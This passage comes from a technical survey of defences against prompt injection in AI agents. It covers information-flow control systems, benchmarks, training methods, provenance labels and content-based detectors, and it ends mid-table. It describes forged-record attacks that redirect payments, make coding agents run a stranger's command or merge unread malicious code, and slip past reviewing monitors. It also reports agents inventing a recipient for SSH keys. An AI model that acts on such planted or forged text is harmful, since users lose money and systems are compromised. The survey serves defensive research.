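Under this standard, planted text may reveal only information that some message could have revealed through the task itself. An agent that answers meeting requests may therefore disclose the calendar, but not a password reset code that it also has in memory.

Dongol's main theorem is that an agent with a fixed plan meets this standard if, no later than the first untrusted read, its software withdraws every tool that planted text could make the agent misuse. If the software waits until after the agent has read the email, planted text can make the agent use the sending tool before it is withdrawn. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

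However, an agent that has lost its sending tool can't answer the email. The definition doesn't count this as a failure because the reference agent has lost the tool too. Software that refused every call would count as perfectly secure. The user could approve a reply, but the approval has to cover the exact message. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves the sending tool, planted text causes the agent to send private data under that approval, and the software then blocks the user's own reply because the approval has been used up. The theorem also doesn't cover agents that choose each step as they go, which is how an agent would normally handle "sort out my week".

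### Hiding data from the model that plans

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, in which an agent chooses one step at a time, without a complete plan, while software labels every message and tool result. To limit label creep, FIDES stores a stranger's email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to Maya. The main model passes the name of the variable holding the emails to an isolated model that has no tools. The isolated model's summary goes into a second variable, and the main model sends the contents of that variable to Maya without reading them. The emails can't affect whom the agent writes to, though text planted in them could still spoil the summary.

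Other tasks depend on what an email contains, such as creating a calendar event if someone has asked for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list, and reveal only that answer to the main model. A stranger can then influence whether the agent creates an event but can't use the answer to describe a new task. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most of AgentDojo's tasks didn't need it.

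Before a tool call, ordinary code applies a policy that can contain two kinds of rule. For a consequential action, the decision to call the tool must rest on trusted data. A policy for sending messages can also require a trusted recipient while allowing untrusted text in the body. For confidentiality, everyone who receives information must have permission to read it, and only people who could read all the sources may read something derived from them:

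readers(new) = readers(x₁) ∩ readers(x₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(xₙ)

allow sending only if recipients ⊆ readers(message)

If Maya and Bob can read one file, and Maya and Alice can read another, a summary of both can go only to Maya.

Costa and colleagues prove that such checks can enforce "explicit secrecy", meaning that private data doesn't flow directly to places an attacker can see. The agent's choices may still reveal private data. If it sends a particular reply only when the user is abroad, anyone who receives that reply can infer that the user is away. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that tracking should also cover influence on decisions. In 400 test scenarios, their tool found more flows from sources to actions than a baseline modelled on FIDES, but it audits an agent's activity offline, so it doesn't block anything.

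These are the results for FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Office tasks completed | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Checks, but no hidden variables | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

On average across the four environments, the agent completed 84% of tasks without checks, 42% with checks alone and 50% with FIDES. Hiding the data thus recovered about a fifth of the tasks lost to the checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over checks alone grew from 8 to 16 percentage points, mainly because o1 handled the variables better. Many of the banking failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

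The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a real system has no list of the fields attackers will use. Their manual count of successful attacks also leaves out those that only changed the agent's wording. Hiding data also slows the agent down. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that defences built on variables substantially increase running time.

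### When the plan has to change

Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan and ignoring every instruction it comes across. Real errands are less predictable. A bank may interrupt a payment to ask for a code it has just emailed to the user, and the agent then has to find that email and use the code.

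In response, Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub project management. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party.

| | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 97 | 60 |
| Tasks that require replanning | 6 | 60 |
| Average steps per task | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Average applications per task | 1.4 | 3.2 |
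| Average tools available | 19.9 | 33.3 |

AgentDyn also restricts planted text to places where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as an advertisement. AgentDojo allows it even in the main text of a harmless person's website.

CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any of the 12 models tested. No attacks succeeded either, but an agent that finishes nothing gives an attacker little to exploit. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to CaMeL's fixed program, which can't include steps that become necessary only later. CaMeL's policies may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on AgentDyn in their work on AutoDojo because it would have needed extensive policies for each environment. The zero completion rate is therefore strong evidence against using CaMeL unchanged for open-ended tasks, but weaker evidence about what a carefully configured version could do.

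Agents in AgentDyn often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. A personal agent could ask, so some tasks that count as failures in the benchmark might succeed with only a short interruption to its user.

### A rule for each value

ROPE, published in August 2026, lets the agent read everything and change its plan freely. It checks only the sensitive parameters of state-changing tools, such as the payee of a payment. For most of these, a value has to come from one of three kinds of text, which Ma and colleagues call trust anchors:

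- **T1:** the user's request, and facts about the user's identity that the platform maintains, such as their email address.
- **T2:** content from an authenticated source that the user named in the request.
- **T3:** protected fields in the user's own records, such as the product numbers of past orders.

Once for each environment, a language model lists the state-changing tools and their sensitive parameters and gives each parameter a default rule. Ma and colleagues reviewed this list and then kept it fixed. There are eight rules:

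| Rule | Values it accepts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | Those in T1 | A new password |
| SOURCED | Those in T1 or T2 | The payee of a payment |
| RECORD | Those in T1 or T3 | The product in a repeat order |
| CONST | One fixed value | A project's new owner, named in the request |
| ONEOF | Any value on a short fixed list | "Dentist" or "Dentist appointment" as an event title |
| DEST | Any file path outside system folders and those that hold credentials | Where to save a download |
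| EXPLICIT | None, unless a fixed value replaces the rule | The project to delete |
| FREE | Any value | An event title that the user left to a web page |

A second language model, the router, adapts the rules to each request. It decides which sources the user named and which defaults don't fit the task. The router reads the request, the list of parameters and trusted account facts, but nothing that the agent fetches, so text planted there can't influence it. The account facts include the user's contacts, on the assumption that attackers can't write to them, but some contacts programs don't meet that assumption.

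No language model takes part in the final check. At step t, the software allows a call to tool f with inputs x only under this condition:

xₚ ∈ Admₜ(rule(f, p)) for every sensitive parameter p

Here xₚ is the value the agent proposes for parameter p, and Admₜ is the set of values the rule accepts at that point. The set can grow as the agent reads more text from accepted sources, so the agent can use an account number it has just found. If the input is a list, such as the recipients of an email, every item has to pass.

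For rules based on anchors, the software looks for the whole value in an accepted text. A value occurs whole if no letter, digit or joining character (one of a few, such as a hyphen or @) comes directly before or after it. An accepted email that mentions plumber-bills.example therefore doesn't authorise bills.example. The software also never splits the proposed value, so a text that names the project "house-plans" doesn't authorise "thief/house-plans".

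### One payment through the check

Suppose John has emailed about the holiday cottage and the user tells the agent, "Pay John what he asks for in his email."

1. The payee of a payment has the default rule SOURCED.
2. The router finds John's address in the contacts, lists it as a named source and leaves the default in place.
3. The agent searches the inbox and finds two messages. One comes from John's authenticated address and gives an account number ending in 4471. The other comes from a stranger who uses the display name "John" and says that the account has changed to one ending in 9026.
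4. The labelling software adds John's message to the accepted texts because the mail platform's record of the sender matches the named source. It treats the stranger's message as untrusted.
5. The stranger's message misleads the agent, which proposes paying the account ending in 9026. That number doesn't appear in any accepted text, so the software refuses the payment.
6. The agent tries again with the number ending in 4471. It appears whole in John's message, and the payment goes ahead.

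The software didn't have to determine whether the stranger's message was suspicious. But the label covers John's entire email, so the check would also accept an account number in a message he had quoted. It would also accept an account number sent by a thief who had broken into his mailbox. The version that Ma and colleagues tested listed a payment's recipient as a sensitive parameter but not its amount, so the check wouldn't have stopped the agent from paying John ten times too much.

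### What the proofs establish

Ma and colleagues prove two propositions about ROPE, which rest on three conditions:

- **Origin integrity:** the platform's records of who wrote something are truthful.
- **Record integrity:** the user's protected records contain only values from trusted origins.
- **Complete enumeration:** the list includes every state-changing tool and every parameter that could cause harm.

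Whoever deploys the agent can check the first and last of these in advance, but the agent could break record integrity while it works. For example, it might copy a thief's account number from a web page into the user's saved payees under the plumber's name. If the user asks it next month to pay the plumber's saved account, the number will look like the user's own record.

The record-closure lemma gives a condition that prevents this. Whenever a tool writes to a field that ROPE will later treat as a trusted record, the value must either come from the platform or pass a rule at least as strict as every rule that may later rely on the field. One rule is at least as strict as another if it rejects every value the other rejects. The proof is by induction. The records start out clean, and each step keeps them clean because an allowed call can add only values of trusted origin, reading changes nothing,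 and a refused call never runs.

**Proposition 1 (origin soundness)** covers the parameters that ROPE checks against an anchor. Any value ROPE accepts for one of them appears in the request or the user's identity, in content from a named source, or in the user's own records. This holds because ROPE checks every listed parameter and accepts only values it finds whole in an accepted text, and the conditions on origins and records ensure that those texts are correctly labeled.

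The proposition doesn't show that the agent picked the right value. If John's email gives both his own account number and the cottage owner's, planted text elsewhere could lead the agent to pay the wrong one. The proposition also doesn't cover parameters under the rule FREE.

Proposition 2 (paraphrase invariance) states that rewording untrusted text can't change whether ROPE accepts a given value, as long as the request and the accepted texts stay the same. This holds because neither the router nor the final check uses untrusted text. New wording can still change which values the agent proposes, but an attack program that kept revising its text raised the attack success rate against ROPE on AgentDojo by at most 0.4 percentage points.

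### How much work the agent still completes

Ma and colleagues compared ROPE with 11 other defences. The strongest of these on AgentDyn was DRIFT, which predicts the course of a task from the request and uses a language model to judge departures from that course. The table shows the task completion rate without attacks, then the attack success rate under a standard attack text.

| Agent's model | No defence | DRIFT | ROPE |
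|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.7% / 49.6% | 18.3% / 3.2% | 36.7% / 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 37.4% | 30.0% / 0.8% | 45.0% / 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% / 50.8% | 18.3% / 2.6% | 21.7% / 0.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.0% / 61.8% | 31.7% / 7.1% | 45.0% / 0.2% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 28 of the 60 tasks with no defense, 22 with ROPE and 11 with DRIFT. ROPE preserved 59% to 84% of the undefended agent's completed tasks, depending on the model. Its lead over DRIFT ranged from 3 percentage points with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 18 with GPT-4o-mini.

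ROPE's advantage was clearest on parameter-open requests, where the user names the action but leaves a detail to other data. Averaged over the four models, agents completed 44.2% of these with ROPE, 24.2% with DRIFT and 56.7% with no defence. Attacks succeeded in 0.6% of cases with ROPE. The eight action-open requests, such as "do what this email asks", were harder. Across the four models, agents completed 5 of 32 attempts with ROPE, 7 with DRIFT and 12 with no defence.

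Hiding untrusted data can itself cause harm. In a test with PFI, a defence that hides such data from the planning model, the user asked the agent to send SSH keys (used to log in to computers) to a colleague, Alice, and said her address was in the inbox. PFI had masked the addresses, so the agent made one up and sent a key there. With ROPE, the agent read Alice's real address and used it.

To find out whether adapting the rules to each request was worthwhile, Ma and colleagues replaced the router with three fixed policies, using GPT-4o-mini on AgentDyn:

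| Policy | Clean task completion | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every checked value must come from the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Default rules only | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Any value found in the environment is acceptable | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| ROPE, with the router | 36.7% | 0.3% |

With the router, the agent had almost as much freedom as under the most permissive policy and was almost as secure as under the strictest. But this result depends on a capable router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, which loosened only 2 default rules over the 60 tasks. Gemini 3 Flash loosened 67, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. Forbidding the router to loosen any default reduced the rate to 0.0% with every router, but agents with the cheaper routers then completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of tasks. ROPE does not use a language model for the final check, but it still needs a capable one to interpret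 the request.

Refusals explain fewer than half of the failures on tasks without an attack. Of the 215 such tasks that failed with ROPE on the two benchmarks, 119 involved no refusal, and the undefended agent also failed 100 of those. Ten others failed because the agent's wording, such as an event title, differed from the accepted text.

The four models that the agents used were all old by August 2026. Li and colleagues had also concentrated on earlier models, because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attack text. On AgentDyn, that text succeeded against an undefended GPT-5-mini only 0.4% of the time, and GPT-5-mini completed 65.0% of tasks when there was no attack. Against this attack, a somewhat newer model without a defence was about as safe as an older one with ROPE, and far more useful. Attacks that the researchers adapted to AgentDyn's scenarios succeeded 2.1% of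 the time against GPT-5-mini and 5.6% against GPT-5.1. Li and colleagues regard existing attacks as weak. ROPE's guarantee doesn't depend on whether an attack is new to the model, but it is still unknown how much less useful work a current model would do with ROPE.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller loss with a later system that checks both where a call's inputs came from and whether the request authorises its effects. On eight benchmarks, task completion fell by at most three percentage points compared with an undefended agent. The system's full guarantee holds only if the software never undoes a block imposed by the provenance check. The version tested could restore a blocked call if the request appeared to authorise it, so the small loss was measured on a version without the full guarantee.

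### The attacks that still worked

Under the standard attack, 51 of ROPE's 3,407 test cases on AgentDojo and AgentDyn ended in success for the attacker.

| How the harm reached its target | Cases |
|---|---|
| In the agent's message to the user | 23 |
| In content sent to an approved recipient | 21 |
| Through a value that the user had left to untrusted text | 7 |

In the 23 cases, the agent's reply recommended a hotel that the attacker wanted to promote. The agent made no harmful tool call, so ROPE had nothing to check. Costa and colleagues' count of zero for FIDES leaves out attacks that only change text, which is one reason not to compare it directly with ROPE's figures.

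In 19 of the 21 cases, the goal was to get the agent to send Alice a phishing link, as it was for the text planted in the article that Bob posted. ROPE accepted the recipient each time, and a message body can legitimately contain almost any text.

The 7 cases were the only successful attacks on AgentDyn. In each, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to text that an attacker could write. The true and false values came from the same source, so checking a value's origin can't distinguish them.

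None of these cases contradicts Proposition 1, because the harm never passed through a parameter that ROPE checks against an anchor. Users could avoid the last kind of case by giving the value themselves. For message bodies, Ma and colleagues suggest that platforms could certify content as well as identity. Without that, they expect protecting free text to require a component that interprets what the user meant. That would probably bring a language model back into the check, and an attacker's wording could influence the model.

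## Can the model itself keep trusted and untrusted data apart?

Checks outside the model can block a payment, but they do little to stop planted text from distorting a summary or a hotel recommendation. Preventing that requires a model that treats a stranger's words differently from its user's. Training has made the newest models very resistant to planted instructions. But models from late 2025 were still easy to mislead with a forged record, and the main tests of newer models don't measure whether that has changed.

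### Training by role

The role marks in an agent's context, such as system, user or tool, affect the model only if it has learned what they mean. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a model to follow an "instruction hierarchy". In some training examples, lower-ranked text conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, and the correct answer was the one the model would have given without seeing the lower-ranked text.

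Two other methods, StruQ and SecAlign, focus on separating instructions from data. StruQ reserves special tokens to mark where the instruction ends and the data begins, and removes any imitations of those tokens from the data. It then trains the model on data with planted instructions, paired with answers that ignore them. SecAlign gives the model two answers for each example, one to the user's request and one to the planted instruction, and trains it to prefer the first.

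OpenAI now trains its models to resist attacks written by GPT-Red, an automated attacker, while still completing legitimate tasks. Such training makes a model less likely to obey a stranger but can't rule it out, so only testing can show how well a particular model resists.

### How often planted instructions still work

Developers publish such tests in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the model that Dots ran on at launch. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-6 Astra with instructions hidden in third-party content, the model resisted 99.79% of the attempts, up from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

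The security company Gray Swan ran a harder test, with 1,810 attacks selected from its own attack contests. The attacks were designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money while coding, using tools or operating a computer. Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

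Anthropic's models also did well on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reported no successful attacks in Anthropic's own 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection. If that was the same benchmark, its rate was below 2.0%. Anthropic has since upgraded that model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

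The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon comes from PromptArmor, a security company with an interest in promoting its own benchmark, *FrontierBreach*. The benchmark tests agents on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. That suggests the model resists more familiar attacks, but it doesn't provide an attack success rate to compare with those of other models.

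The rates that are available count different things:

| Model | Test | What the rate counts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, through third-party content | Single attempts | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | At least one success in 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser tests | Attacks across 129 scenarios | 0% |
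| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | Single attempts | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 78.6% |

The two Gray Swan results don't rank the companies, because the selection of attacks and the safeguards in use may have differed.

The number of attempts matters a great deal for an inbox, since a stranger can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

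P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts were independent, an attack success rate of 0.21% per attempt would become 3.1% after 15 attempts and 34% after 200. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same calculation would turn 17.8% per attempt into near certainty after 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%, apparently because some scenarios withstood every attempt.

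The setting also made a large difference for Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. According to VentureBeat, it resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. On the graphical interface, added safeguards reduced the attack success rate at 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). Attack success rates have fallen a long way since then. But even a low rate matters for a product with millions of users, because an attacker can send the same email to all of them.

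A model can also get better at resisting planted instructions while becoming easier to persuade that someone has given permission. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 achieved a record result on the injection benchmark, but in the company's automated tests of behaviour it accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

### A forged record instead of an order

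The tests by OpenAI and Gray Swan use planted instructions, but the agent data injection attacks that Choi and colleagues published in July 2026 work without any. For example, a user tells the agent, "Pay John what he asks for in his email." A stranger sends an email whose body contains text formatted to look like a separate message from John, with the stranger's account number in it. The mail service returns one email, but the model reads it as two and pays the stranger's account.

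The attack crosses the boundary Choi and colleagues draw between trusted data, which the tool or the agent generates, and untrusted data, which an attacker can control. Trusted data includes a message's sender field, a web page's address and the name of the tool the agent called. The model relies on this data to interpret the untrusted data. For example, it uses the sender field to identify who wrote the message body.

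Trusted and untrusted data reach the model in one piece of structured text. Many tools use JSON, a format that separates fields and records with punctuation. An ordinary program reads JSON by exact rules. If an email's body contains the same punctuation, the mail tool marks it as plain text, so the program doesn't treat it as the end of a field. A language model has no such rules and relies on what it has learned about how records usually look, so it may treat text that resembles a boundary as a real one.

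Training a model to separate instructions from data doesn't help here, because the real sender field and the forged one are both data. The forgery changes only which words the model attributes to John. Role marks don't distinguish the two fields either, because the whole search result has the single role "tool".

Choi and colleagues tested six models on emails, calendar events, shared files and other records, with 157 test cases in all. The questions were simple, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events there were. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's false data.

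| Model | JSON records | Web page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

Without an attack, the models correctly answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web page questions. They could read both formats well enough that a general lack of ability doesn't explain the results.

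The researchers then gave GPT-5.2 the tools and tasks of AgentDojo. With no defence beyond the model's own training, planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attacks, and forged data succeeded in 49.1% of 108 attacks. Forged data had its highest success rate, 50.0%, when the researchers added a classifier that looks for hostile text.

The 99.79% for GPT-6 Astra therefore doesn't measure how often it would mistake a stranger's text for John's. Choi and colleagues tested no models released after late 2025, and newer ones may well be better at this. They suggest extending role training to the boundary between trusted and untrusted data.

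The same weakness affected products. In Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the browser agent Nanobrowser, a forged entry in a product review could make an agent that was only summarising reviews click "Buy Now". In the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, a stranger's comment could pass for one by a project's maintainer, and the agent then ran the stranger's command on the developer's computer. A forged record showing that they had already reviewed a piece of code could also make these three agents merge malicious code they had never read. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

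### Approval based on false evidence

Several of these products asked the user before acting, and the attacks still worked. Claude in Chrome requested confirmation before a click but didn't identify the element or explain why it wanted to click it, so a user couldn't tell the purchase button from a link to more reviews.

The coding agents gave their users more information, showing the command they wanted to run and their reasons, but the reasons were wrong. They relied on the forged comment, so users read that a maintainer had recommended the fix. Before the malicious merge, the agent likewise described a review of harmless code. A developer could have discovered the truth by checking the project's page, but the agent was supposed to do that checking.

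A second model that reviews the agent's actions didn't give people much better evidence. When Choi and colleagues added one, it allowed 94 of the 108 attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the forged data as the problem in only one of the 14. Its reasons for referring the other 13 were unrelated, and someone who found them unconvincing might well have approved the action.

Approval works better when the user sees what is really happening. OpenAI tested its models on office and browser tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol a policy on when to ask the user reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. For GPT-6 Astra, they fell from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tasks were difficult because they were unclear, and asking the user can resolve that. But if the agent relies on a forged record, its question will mislead the user.

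Ordinary software should therefore write the confirmation message, using the original record and not the model's account of it. In the browser attack, the agent's software kept a list that matched each identifier to a real element on the page, so it could have told the user that the next click would be on "Buy Now". For John's payment, the software could show the sender's address that the mail service recorded for the message containing the account number. The user would then see a stranger's address beside John's name. This wouldn't help if a thief had taken over John's mailbox.

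### Identifiers an attacker can't predict

The browser attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The vulnerable agents numbered the elements of a page in order, so an attacker could predict the purchase button's number. Atlas gave each element a random identifier when the agent read the page. An attacker has to write the review before then, so they can't know which identifier the button will get. The paper's example identifier has eight characters after a fixed prefix. If each is one of 16 digits and letters, there are 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, possibilities.

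Choi and colleagues tested the same idea on all six models. With random identifiers on web pages, every attack failed unless the attacker had the right one. When the researchers gave the attacker the identifier, success rates returned to between 60.0% and 100.0%. The protection thus depends on keeping the identifier secret, as the models were no better at recognising a forgery.

For JSON records, the researchers added a random ending to each field's name and told the model to trust only fields with that ending. Attacks then succeeded at most 3.0% of the time, even when the attacker knew the ending. The added instruction may explain why the results differed from those for web pages, although the researchers didn't test it separately.

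Random names were less effective in the full agent test, where they cut the success rate of forged-data attacks from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added an item to a list that the agent processed as a whole. For example, if the user asks for the total of last month's payments, a model may include a forged payment without looking up a field by name. The method also needs named fields or elements, so it can't protect a document that is just text.

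| Defence, with GPT-5.2 | Forged-data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which enforces rules on tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with its strictest tracking | 0.0% | 36.5% |

Removing suspicious punctuation from outsiders' text was less practical. It reduced the attack success rate on JSON records to at most 3.0%, but the rate of correct answers when there was no attack fell to between 67.9% and 72.3%. Web addresses and file paths contain the same punctuation, and the agent often needs them intact.

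Random identifiers add little overhead, but the attacks that still succeeded show that their protection is limited. The model can use them to confirm that a field is genuine only when it checks the field's name. Otherwise, it still has to infer from the text where one person's words end and another's begin.

### Putting the label inside the model

In September 2026, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, proposed giving the model this information directly. Their "provenance-aware transformer" attaches a label to every token before the model processes it. The application supplies the labels, which sort text into four "rings":

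| Ring | What it contains | Its status |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system prompt | Sets the rules |
| 1 | The model's own earlier output | The model can build on it |
| 2 | The user's messages and other content the application trusts | Ordinary context for the task |
| 3 | Untrusted outside content | Suppressed, whatever its wording |

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. Zhang and colleagues add a second list that depends only on the ring:

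xᵢ = token(tᵢ) + α · origin(rᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the token at position i, rᵢ is its ring, and the model learns both the origin list and its strength, α. Without α, later steps that rescale the numbers could make the label too weak to have an effect.

Most of the protection comes from a change to attention, the step in which the model decides how much each position should draw on the others. Normally it computes a score from the content of two positions alone. The new version adds a term for their rings:

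score(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d + B(rᵢ, rⱼ)

The lists qᵢ and kⱼ come from the tokens at the two positions, and d is the length of each list. B is a table of 16 numbers, one for each pair of rings. At the start of the second stage of training, B is strongly negative where the model's output or the user's text draws on ring 3, and zero everywhere else. The user's text needs this restriction too, because the stranger's words could otherwise reach the answer through it.

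A token's weight in attention is proportional to e raised to its score, so a B of −10 would divide an untrusted token's weight relative to the others by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Persuasive wording can still raise the first part of the score but can't change the ring.

Zhang and colleagues added these parts to four existing models with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters. They first trained them on 105,000 ordinary examples, so that the models could work with the new signals. They then used 60,200 further examples, about 24,000 of which had planted instructions. For comparison, they gave the same models safety training without the rings. These are the attack success rates on one test with unfamiliar tasks and attacks:

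| Model | Original | Trained without rings | Trained with rings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 33.79% | 13.90% | 0.05% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 21.30% | 2.32% | 0.03% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.83% | 3.74% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.58% | 17.77% | 0.03% |

Both kinds of training brought the attack success rate below 1% on attacks like those in the training examples. The rings helped mainly against new attacks, as one would expect if the model relied more on the label than on familiar wording. With LLaMA-3-8B, SecAlign did about as well as the new design on two of the three unfamiliar tests, but on the third, attacks succeeded 6.9% of the time against SecAlign and 0.0% against the new design.

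The researchers also ran two attack programs that used the full details of LLaMA-3-8B to search for effective text. These succeeded about 50% of the time against the original model, but only 1.44% and 1.56% of the time against the trained one. When the researchers switched off the B term in the trained model, attacks in the four ordinary tests succeeded between 67.56% and 89.66% of the time, far more often than against the original. The trained model depended on the attention term, and the label added to each token gave little protection by itself.

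These are strong results, but the labels made the task easier than it would be in an inbox. In the training examples, Zhang and colleagues put a harmless document in ring 2 and only the instruction planted inside it in ring 3, so the labels picked out exactly the words the model should ignore. An application can't label the dentist's email this way, because one outsider wrote the whole message and nothing marks which sentences are hostile. If the application puts the whole email in ring 3, the model largely loses the new appointment time along with any planted instruction.

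Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate content in ring 3 is suppressed in the same way as an attack. Their test of usefulness doesn't measure this loss, because its 805 general requests include no outsider's documents. On those requests, a judging model preferred the modified models' answers to the originals' between 42.7% and 60.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. They suggest using more rings, or suppressing sources of mixed trust only moderately. Moderate suppression would let the dentist's message through, but would also weaken the protection against anything planted in it.

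Their attacks try to make the model carry out a different task or produce harmful content, but none forges metadata by imitating a sender field or a separate record. The design could help in principle. If the real sender field were in ring 2 and the message body in ring 3, a forged sender inside the body would keep the body's label, however convincing it looked. But the model would also have to read the body well enough to find John's account number, and the current version suppresses the body.

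Two strangers' emails would also both be in ring 3, so the label wouldn't distinguish them. More rings could, but someone would have to train the model to read text in a ring without obeying it. Repeating Choi and colleagues' tests on such a model would show whether this works. The application would also need a trustworthy label for each field, and MCP doesn't yet have a standard way to supply one.

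## How well does judging data by its content work?

Most web pages and many files have no trustworthy record of who wrote them. A defence can still check what their text says or what it makes the agent do. These checks stop most familiar attacks, but most of the checks do much worse when an attacker keeps rewriting the text until it gets through.

### Detectors, judges and causal tests

A detector classifies text as hostile or harmless before the agent reads it. PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are small language models trained on examples of both. In Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo set-up, the software splits each tool result into sentences, scores each one and removes those that look hostile. In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a December bill stored in a file, and the file contained an instruction to send money to an attacker. PIGuard removed nearly all of the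 instruction, and the attack failed because the agent found nothing to act on in what was left.

An alignment judge checks whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. Task Shield compares every tool call with the user's stated goal. DRIFT predicts from the request which tools and inputs the agent will need, then judges any departures from them. If the user asks the agent to pay the plumber and planted text leads it to try to forward the mailbox, the judge should refuse, because forwarding mail doesn't help pay the plumber.

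Causal tests rerun the agent with part of its input changed, to find out what made it choose an action. MELON replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent still tries to forward the mailbox, something it read must have caused that, so MELON blocks the call.

AttriGuard works the other way round, keeping the user's request and weakening the outside text. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, illustrate it with an agent that reads a web page containing planted text:

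1. The agent reads the page and proposes to send a message that the planted text called for.
2. A language model rewrites the page so that it still informs but no longer commands. Structured data becomes prose, and sentences addressed to the reader become reports of what the page says.
3. The software gives the agent the same request and the same history of actions, but with the rewritten page, and asks for its next step.
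4. The new run doesn't produce the message, so the software blocks it. In a matching example without an attack, both runs produce the same call, which saves text to a notepad, and the call goes ahead.

The test approximates the effect of outside text on a proposed call c:

effect(c) = log P(c | original text) − log P(c | weakened text)

A large value means that the agent would probably not have made the call without the outside text's influence. Developers often can't obtain these probabilities from commercial models, so AttriGuard checks only whether the agent still makes the call without the outside text's influence. A call with the same tool and inputs passes. If the tool is the same but the inputs differ, another language model checks whether the call still fits the request. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a related method that removes one passage at a time and looks for an untrusted passage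 that influences the action more than the user's request does.

### Results without labels

A content check could allow the genuine electricity bill that ROPE refused to pay, as long as nothing in the bill looked hostile. It could also stop an attack from a genuine account. If a thief emailed from the plumber's account to ask for the user's private files, the email would pass every check on its sender, but a judge could still detect that sending those files was unrelated to the user's request.

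He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo with four models and four fixed attack texts, and none of the attacks succeeded. In their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash below, PromptArmor is a filter that uses an ordinary language model to remove planted instructions.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Average attack success rate | Seconds per task, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
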